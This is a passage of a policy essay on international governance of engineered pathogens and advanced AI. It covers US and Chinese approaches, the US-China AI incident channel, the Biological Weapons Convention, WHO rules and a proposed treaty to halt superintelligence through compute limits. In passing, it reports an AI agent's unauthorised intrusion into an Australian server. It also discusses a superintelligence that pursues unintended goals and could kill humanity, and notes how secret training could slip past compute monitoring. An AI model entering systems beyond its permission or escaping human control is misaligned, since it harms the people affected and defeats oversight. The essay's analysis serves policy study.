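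However, the policy works through federal funding, and a condition on research grants would not have affected the laboratory in Reedley, whose owners sold medical test kits. An executive order of May 2025 had called for a separate strategy for research without federal funding. It also told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work in China and in other countries with inadequate oversight. Withholding funding can influence a foreign laboratory without breaking the rule of non-intervention, but only if the laboratory wants American money.

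The US federal government relies largely on a voluntary agreement to govern AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the Accord, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. An external auditor may still find faults that a company would rather not know about. But the best reason for leaving authority with national governments is that they can compel people, and the US government chose not to use that power in the Accord.

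### How China applies it

China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, it supports talks within the UN on a new international institution. It also asks suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply, and opposes using AI to interfere in those countries' internal affairs. After the September 2026 summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, China's foreign ministry again called for a central UN role and described talks with Washington as an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

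China can support a large role for the UN without accepting foreign control of its own laboratories and companies, because the UN General Assembly can only recommend rules on AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made the limits fairly clear after the same summit. He defined respect between the two countries as including respect for sovereignty and for each country's choice of social system and "development path", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

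China's own path is to move faster on AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to spread AI through the economy. It aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government with these targets has little reason to join a slowdown, and Xi has not offered one. According to the Hindustan Times article *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, he told Trump at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent misuse.

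China regulates both technologies at home. Under its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk or medium-risk biotechnology research, and they must get approval for it or register it. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require some providers to pass a security assessment. Those rules exempt companies that develop such systems without offering them to the public in China, so they don't cover a new model while its developer is still testing it internally.

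### National laws that reach abroad

Supporters of national control can point out that laws sometimes bind foreign companies. The European Union's AI Act, which binds all its member states, applies to any company that places an AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer must then meet the law's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing that risk, securing the model and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

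The Act gets its force from those customers, which also limits it. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as military and national security uses. A developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use may fall outside the Act, and one with no business or assets in Europe may never pay a fine. The method hardly works for engineered pathogens, because State B's laboratory has nothing to sell in Europe, yet an infected passenger could still carry its pathogen there.

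California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing internal testing. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the largest developers must send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

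This California law protects people far outside the state because so many leading developers are there. But it probably would not have helped Australia much in the Medicare case. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agent injured nobody. It also requires developers to report incidents to California, not to the country whose server an agent has entered. The law itself is at risk, since Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

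### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

If governments keep control, they can still warn one another. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has been the main American voice on these talks, said they were meant to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, but insisted that the United States had to keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 20 September he proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion (Stanciuc,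 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

The leaders accepted the idea within a week. The Chinese government's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in two sentences. The governments will hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and will set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House gave the same account, except that it said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing replied only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference could matter because an official who took "SI incident" literally might exclude failures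 of ordinary AI systems.

Neither text defines an incident or specifies what information a warning should contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not announced who would operate the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. The best reason to have the channel is to prevent one side from mistaking a technical accident for an attack, but the same article reports a warning by Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that this could happen without shared criteria.

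Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would require each government to reveal more about failures at its own companies, but with a high one the warning might come too late to be useful.

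Triolo also pointed out that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. A government cannot share information about an incident it does not know about. OpenAI took almost two months to record the Australian breach, so even an excellent hotline could not have been used to report it during that time.

The choice of staff could be just as important. When the two countries met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Washington treated the earlier talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to treat them more as a way to steady the whole relationship.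 The new dialogue has begun within the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during the September round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can arrange a meeting quickly, but they may not be the right people to interpret an urgent warning about a model.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences on AI. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not mention model testing or human command. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent had earlier suggested that the talks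 could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The spread of these capabilities is probably the easiest place to start, since neither government benefits if a chatbot helps a terrorist group.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

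The next day Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, because it would let an AI system choose targets by itself once a person had started the operation. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that "AI remains under human control", in a line from Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed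 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The channel may also fail when the two countries most need it. Under a 1998 agreement, they hold talks about safety at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024. A dispute over chips or Taiwan could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. If he is right, a warning system that both sides answer would be a considerable success, even though it would impose no controls.

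### What the UN panel and Dialogue can add

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. They publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary must be relevant to policy but may not recommend specific policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

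Neither body can inspect a data centre, demand a company's records or make rules, and their mandate excludes military AI. The panel could still describe incidents and dangers in terms that experts from many countries accept, which Washington and Beijing have not managed to do. Governments might then use those terms in their own laws and hotlines. The United States is unlikely to take the lead. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

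### When a state will not or cannot act

National governments do best at the first task of a security regime, which is to set a clear rule. EU and California laws give engineers numbers and deadlines, which the customary duty of care does not provide. Their training-compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, but a developer can comply with both.

Detection is much harder across a border because officials lack the search warrants, company records and informants they have at home, and depend on what another government knows and is willing to tell them. Neither published account of the US-China channel describes a right for one side to check the other's alerts, or to ask why there was no alert.

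National control is strongest against private attackers, whom almost every government wants to stop. It is weaker when the danger comes from a respected laboratory or a company the economy depends on, because ministers may not want to believe the warnings. It offers no remedy against a government's own secret weapons programme, since the police answer to that same government.

National governments also do most of the work of limiting the harm, because they run or regulate the hospitals, vaccine supplies and power grids. But a country must be told about an outbreak before it can prepare for it. The United States has left the WHO, the main body through which governments organise these warnings, although other countries can still contact the US government directly.

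The main weakness of this view is that some states cannot or will not act. Supporters of national control have a good answer for states that lack inspectors or secure laboratories, because these states can accept money and training from abroad without giving up any authority. They have a much weaker answer for a state that could close a dangerous laboratory but chooses not to. Other states can complain, offer help or cut off trade, but they could do these things under any system of governance.

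Supporters reply that no other body has the means to act either. An international agency has no army, and its inspectors need a government's permission to enter. This argument largely holds for stopping a state that breaks the rules, but it holds less well for detecting the violation. In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found that its declaration about its plutonium could not be right. North Korea refused to let them inspect two further sites, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

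## The view that biological treaties should be strengthened

The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration because it had inspectors in the country. There are no equivalent inspectors for biological weapons. Supporters of stronger biological treaties think that the BWC sets the right rule, but that states never created an organisation to check compliance.

They have some grounds for thinking the rule works. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, because generals may also have disliked a weapon that could infect their own troops, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft the ban, ran a huge secret programme after joining it.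 Still, no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, which most arms control negotiators would consider a good starting point.

### What the articles require

Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins. Lawyers call this a general-purpose ban because it depends on what the material is for, not on a list of named germs. It therefore covers viruses that nobody had imagined in 1972. When the parties met in August 2026, the chair mentioned recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses unknown in nature, which Article I covers without amendment.

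The drawback, as Wilson pointed out, is that a flask of virus can be legal or illegal depending on why someone has it. If State B's laboratory is really working on a vaccine and holds only the small amounts it needs for that, B is probably not breaking Article I, even if the work is reckless.

Four other articles are meant to make the ban work:

- **Article IV** obliges each party to prohibit and prevent these activities on its own territory.
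- **Article V** obliges the parties to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. Since 1986 a party has been able to ask for a formal meeting of all of them.
- **Article VI** lets a party that finds another in breach complain to the Security Council, with its evidence. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
- **Article X** obliges parties to help one another use biology peacefully, through the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

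Article X causes the most argument. Many developing countries see it as a promise of technology in return for giving up biological weapons. But Article III forbids parties to help anyone make these weapons, and exporting countries rely on it when they refuse to sell certain equipment. A country that is refused a fermenter may suspect that the exporter is protecting its own industry.

### A treaty with almost no staff

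The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an organisation in The Hague with about 500 staff, including inspectors who visit chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which had three staff until the parties agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The unit arranges meetings, collects documents and helps governments that ask for help, but it has no authority to investigate anyone.

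The BWC also has no standing body of scientists. The parties review the treaty about every five years, and genetics can change a lot in that time. Since 1987 they have also exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks. The parties have made a political commitment to send these reports but are not legally required to. Only a little over half of them have done so in recent years, and nobody checks whether the reports are accurate.

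State A could therefore read B's report, if B sent one, and call a meeting to discuss it, but the treaty gives A no right to see the laboratory.

### How the verification protocol failed

The parties tried to fix this in the 1990s. A group of government experts studied 21 possible ways to check compliance and concluded in 1993 that some of them, used together, could be useful. Another group began negotiating a legally binding protocol in January 1995. By spring 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

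Under the text, states would have declared their most relevant sites, such as high-security laboratories, defence programmes and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and asked for explanations when a declaration looked wrong. A state that suspected a breach could have requested an investigation, which would have gone ahead if the organisation's executive council approved.

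On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that no redrafting could save it. The United States gave three main reasons. Inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, because the equipment also has civilian uses and a weapons project can be small. Their visits could expose drug companies' trade secrets and American defence research. The protocol might also weaken export controls.

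European governments, including close American allies, replied that the text was imperfect but better than nothing. They thought declarations and visits would make cheating harder to hide, even if these measures could not prove that a site was innocent. Other governments had their own complaints. China and Iran wanted exporters to stop restricting sales to countries that had joined the treaty. Russia wanted agreed lists of agents and quantities, which several Western governments feared would undermine the general-purpose ban. But none of them rejected the whole text, and after the American decision none had to show whether it would have accepted inspections.

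That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and delegates suspended the review conference for a year because they could not agree on a final document. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, note that a few parties still blame the treaty's weaknesses mainly on the American decision. China, Iran and Russia are the most vocal.

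The United States was right that a visit could not prove B's laboratory harmless, but that is a high standard for an inspection. A visit might still show that B had not declared some of the equipment there, or that the staff could not explain what the equipment was for. State A would have gained a legal way to request a visit, which it lacks today.

### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

In 2022 Russia invoked Articles V and VI of the Biological Weapons Convention to accuse the United States of helping Ukraine develop biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did public health work, and that American support for them had begun as an effort to secure dangerous material left over from the Soviet Union.

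At Russia's request, the parties held a formal meeting under Article V in August and September. Most of the states that spoke did not accept the accusation, and the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion. In October Russia made the first ever complaint under Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of Council members to investigate. The proposal failed on 2 November with two of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

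UN disarmament officials told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Russia's evidence persuaded hardly anyone, but Russia could keep repeating the charge because no independent inspector had examined it. An inspectorate would therefore help a falsely accused state as well as its accuser. If Ukraine had brought a complaint against Russia instead, Russia could have vetoed any investigation.

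### The working group's last week

A month after that vote, the Ninth Review Conference created a working group open to every party. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out its task, which is to develop measures, possibly legally binding, on seven subjects: international cooperation, science, transparency, verification, national laws, help after an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

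The conference had hoped for a report before the end of 2025, but the group's December session closed without one, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded. The group met again in February and August 2026, and its last session is due from 7 to 11 December.

The draft would create two permanent bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms. One would follow developments in science and report to the parties every year, helped by experts serving in a personal capacity. The other would organise peaceful cooperation and have a trust fund. The draft also includes more help with the yearly reports, a network of laboratories and a new group to discuss verification. It does not provide for inspectors, so adopting the whole draft would give State A only better scientific advice about B's work and somewhere to argue for inspections.

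Even these modest steps are contested. Going into the August session, nearly all delegations broadly supported the draft, and the recent objections had come from Iran and Russia. During the session the United States also held out on several points. The main disputes in CBW Events' daily reports and in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations were these:

| Subject | Positions in August 2026 |
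|---|---|
| Export controls | Some importing states want to challenge refusals to sell; exporting states want the final decision |
| Verification | The United States questioned references to legally binding measures; India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties |
| Trust fund | The United States opposed wording that would let donors outside the treaty contribute; the Netherlands was unlikely to pay if the European Union could not |
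| Reports on cooperation | The United States and Germany wanted the new body to have the option of reporting; Iran wanted a firm commitment |
| Decisions in the science body | Russia linked its agreement to the principle of consensus; Germany wanted to leave that open |

Delegates even disagreed about the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. China wanted the report to acknowledge them, while the United States wanted to delete the reference.

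The August session closed with 93.5% of the text agreed, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft is less safe than this number makes it look, because all agreement is provisional and a state may withdraw it if the report as a whole fails. The remaining paragraphs also include the ones that states have fought over for decades. However, diplomats often save their concessions for the last few days.

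The report is meant for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, whose dates the parties will choose at their annual meeting on 14 to 16 December. The chair wants the conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, because a measure that needs more preparation might have to wait for the next review in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for another four years of talks after a failure.

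CBW Events reported in 2025 that the first phase of reform would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget, but that budget pays for a handful of staff and some meetings, so money is a smaller obstacle than it may sound. Negotiators may also prepare for too few kinds of attack. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that the new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and risks from AI.

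### Investigating an attack or a mysterious outbreak

The UN Secretary-General can investigate the suspected use of biological weapons without the Security Council's approval. The General Assembly asked for this power in 1987, and the Council endorsed it the following year. Experts wrote guidelines in 1989, which the Assembly approved in 1990. Any UN member may report a suspected chemical or biological attack. The Secretary-General can then assemble a team from lists of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. The team interviews witnesses, takes samples and reports its findings.

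No permanent member can veto such an investigation, but the team still cannot enter a country without its government's permission. In March 2013 Syria itself asked for an investigation of a suspected chemical attack, but negotiations over access kept the team out until August. The team then confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin on a large scale near Damascus. The UN has never used the mechanism for a biological attack, and it has no full-time team ready for one.

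In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review the mechanism, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The main guidelines predate cheap genetic sequencing, so they could well need updating. But a review would also give states a chance to limit the Secretary-General's freedom to act without the Council, which is the mechanism's best feature.

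The Secretary-General's mechanism also depends on someone alleging an attack. If people in State A fall ill with an unfamiliar virus, A may not know whether it came from an animal, an accident or a weapon. The WHO can study the outbreak as a health problem, but it has no mandate to investigate weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group in Washington, has proposed a joint assessment mechanism that would bring health and security experts together to cover the gap between the WHO and the Secretary-General's mechanism. State A could then ask where a virus came from without accusing State B of an attack, and B might find that request easier to accept.

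B could still refuse to hand over its records. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group on the origin of COVID-19 said it could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied information the group requested about laboratories in Wuhan. A joint mechanism would have faced the same refusal. It would mostly help by starting an investigation sooner, while samples are fresh and before governments have publicly committed themselves to an explanation.

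### What governments owe the WHO

The International Health Regulations already bind almost every state. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event on its territory may be an international health emergency, whatever caused it. It must also respond when the WHO asks about reports from other sources. If the government does not cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency even if the affected country objects.

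These duties are probably more useful to State A than anything in the BWC, because A does not have to show that B was making a weapon or even that B's laboratory was involved. But they apply only once there is an event to report, and the WHO cannot investigate on B's territory without B's consent.

The 2024 amendments took effect for most parties in September 2025. They added a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help governments carry out the regulations. The committee can advise but cannot punish anyone. The regulations confirm that states have a sovereign right to make their own health laws.

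The WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Its parties would have to plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks, make laboratories safer, and support vaccine research and production in more parts of the world. Many of these duties depend on what a country's laws and resources allow. Under Article 22, the WHO has no authority to change national laws or to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. The text therefore offers little support for fears that the agreement would put the WHO in control of national health policy, or for hopes that it would force a careless government to act.

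The agreement does not yet bind any country. The WHO (2026) explained that it needs 60 ratifications and that countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Talks on the annex missed their first deadline in May 2026.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

The dispute behind the annex began in early 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratory network. By then, H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would probably never be able to afford. Her government claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory.

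Withholding the samples endangered everyone, because scientists need recent samples to see whether a flu virus is adapting to humans. But the complaint was fair, and other governments accepted much of it. Under a WHO framework agreed in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use the samples contribute money and sign contracts promising vaccines or other help.

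The framework covers only influenza. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over while poorer countries waited. Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement would extend a similar bargain to other pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices.

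Negotiators still disagree about what a scientist or company must promise before using the data. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that many lower-income countries want guarantees in advance, and some propose a closed database whose users would register and sign contracts with the WHO. Wealthier countries want scientists to have the data quickly and without such conditions. They cite January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus and vaccine developers around the world could start work immediately.

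Indonesia had some leverage in 2007 because companies needed the physical virus. A company today can do much of the work from a genetic sequence, so a country that has published its sequence has nothing left to withhold. James Love, the director of Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell a product based on it. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, replies that a company approached five years later could refuse.

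Love's proposal would slow research less, but it would work only if enough countries with large markets made the contract a condition of sale. The United States, which has one of the largest markets, has left the WHO and is not taking part in the talks. It is making its own deals with individual countries, and some of these deals exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares them to termites in a house still under construction. A poor country may reasonably prefer aid now to a promise of vaccines later, but each country that accepts such a deal has less reason to insist on the common system.

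Delegates at the September 2026 round also discussed more basic questions, such as which pathogens and laboratories the system should cover. They reached no consensus but thought their positions were getting closer, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says the new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, a year after the original deadline. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Rebel News article critical of the agreement, reports that formal talks will resume in January.

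### Reform when one state can say no

BWC members make decisions by consensus, which is a serious obstacle to introducing inspections. One government can quietly block a reform that nearly 190 others want by asking for more time or objecting to a word. The threat of an objection also weakens a text, because negotiators remove whatever might provoke one.

Voting would not solve this by itself. In 1996 India blocked consensus in Geneva on a treaty banning nuclear tests. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority, but India never signed and the treaty is still not in force. Supporters of a biological protocol could also take their text to the General Assembly and then inspect one another. Their inspections would not cover states that stayed out, and the United States, Russia and China have some of the laboratories that other states would most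 like to inspect.

Some delegates in Geneva have begun to ask whether another forum would be better than the Biological Weapons Convention. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose parties could set up scientific advice and investigations of alleged use. The Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so its parties could avoid the long argument over exports and cooperation. But it bans the use of biological weapons in war, not their development, so investigators would usually arrive after an attack.

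The treaty is also poorly suited to stopping private attackers. It binds states, and applies to a terrorist or a reckless company only through the national laws that Article IV requires. Security Council Resolution 1540 separately obliges every state to have laws against such groups, but these laws are of little use without inspectors and police to enforce them. A stronger BWC could help governments write laws and train inspectors, and companies can screen DNA orders, but national governments would still have to do most of the work of stopping private groups.

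Littlewood and Lentzos describe an incremental approach, in which states improve the treaty through many smaller steps instead of waiting for one large agreement. States can take these steps alone, in pairs or together, and outside the BWC where necessary. A government can publish its yearly report or invite foreign experts into its laboratories. France, Germany and several other states have already held such visits without needing any other state to agree. Governments can also pay to train the UN Secretary-General's experts.

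These steps will not expose a secret weapons programme, because a state that is hiding one will not volunteer for a visit, or will choose which building to show. The working group's draft acknowledges that voluntary measures are no substitute for verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also warns that new bodies will matter only if states give them money, expertise and political support. But voluntary visits would give experts practice at telling a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory, which the United States said in 2001 that inspectors could not do. If most countries with high-security laboratories accepted such visits, State B would also find it harder to explain its refusal.

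## The view that a treaty should halt advanced AI

States can improve the biological treaties in small steps because each step makes an attack or an accident a little less likely. Supporters of a halt on advanced AI don't think small steps will work for superintelligence, because the first serious mistake might kill everyone. They want governments to stop anyone in any country from building it until researchers know how to control it.

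An automated training process determines an AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the system will do in a new situation, so one far more capable than people might pursue goals its developers never intended. It could kill humanity to stop people building a rival system, or as a side effect of something else it was doing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve this problem in time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence.

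Their case for a halt holds even if the probability of disaster is modest. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and point out that governments demand strict precautions in the nuclear industry against far smaller risks. If they are right about the danger, a halt by cautious countries alone would achieve little. They estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer might take a couple of years.

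The halt must therefore cover every country, including those that never agreed to it. Since a treaty cannot bind a state that stays out, Scher and colleagues rely on the influence of the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country. Only members could buy and use AI chips, and they would do so under supervision.

### What the draft agreement contains

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director-general could act alone to change the training limits, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Every other country would accept limits that two governments could change without its consent.

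This is still less centralised than the same researchers' earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence. The new text leaves most of the checking to American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services.

The limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, except for uses the technical body considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
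| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The first limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's, and those laws only impose duties on developers who exceed their thresholds. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit. Under the treaty, companies could keep running these models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

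Within 120 days, each country would also have to place any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, which makes the banned runs impractical on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups this small would be difficult.

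Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as it can veto a Security Council resolution against itself. The other country could still rely on the inspectors at declared sites and on its own intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they propose that states first exchange information and build confidence, then add restrictions until they reach the full agreement. The chip rules could also come in stages. Countries might declare their largest data centres, with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, in the first ten days, and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. But this would give governments more time to hide the smaller ones.

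The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The draft leaves the exact conditions open but suggests several:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI alignment, which means making systems pursue the goals people intend;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
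- a cautious development project exists under global monitoring.

Governments might add other conditions for lifting the halt, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Because Council decisions need consensus, either the United States or China could refuse to lift it, and the other would have to keep observing the halt or break the agreement.

Researchers would also have to build their record mostly on today's models. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this was impossible in 2023, when people first proposed a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares trying it then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considers current models a "gold mine" for this research. If superintelligence differs from today's models as much as they differ from those of 2023, his comparison would apply again, and experts might never agree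 that the second condition had been met.

### Why a fixed limit wears away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP will take 10^24 / *r*^*t*. It will have fallen a hundredfold, to 10^22, when *r*^*t* = 100, so:

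*t* = log 100 / log *r*

This takes about 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and about 2.6 years if *r* is 6. After that, a company could legally train the system that the agreement was meant to prevent, without telling anyone.

Secret training would become practical sooner. Today, sixteen H100s take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of progress, and in less than three months after two.

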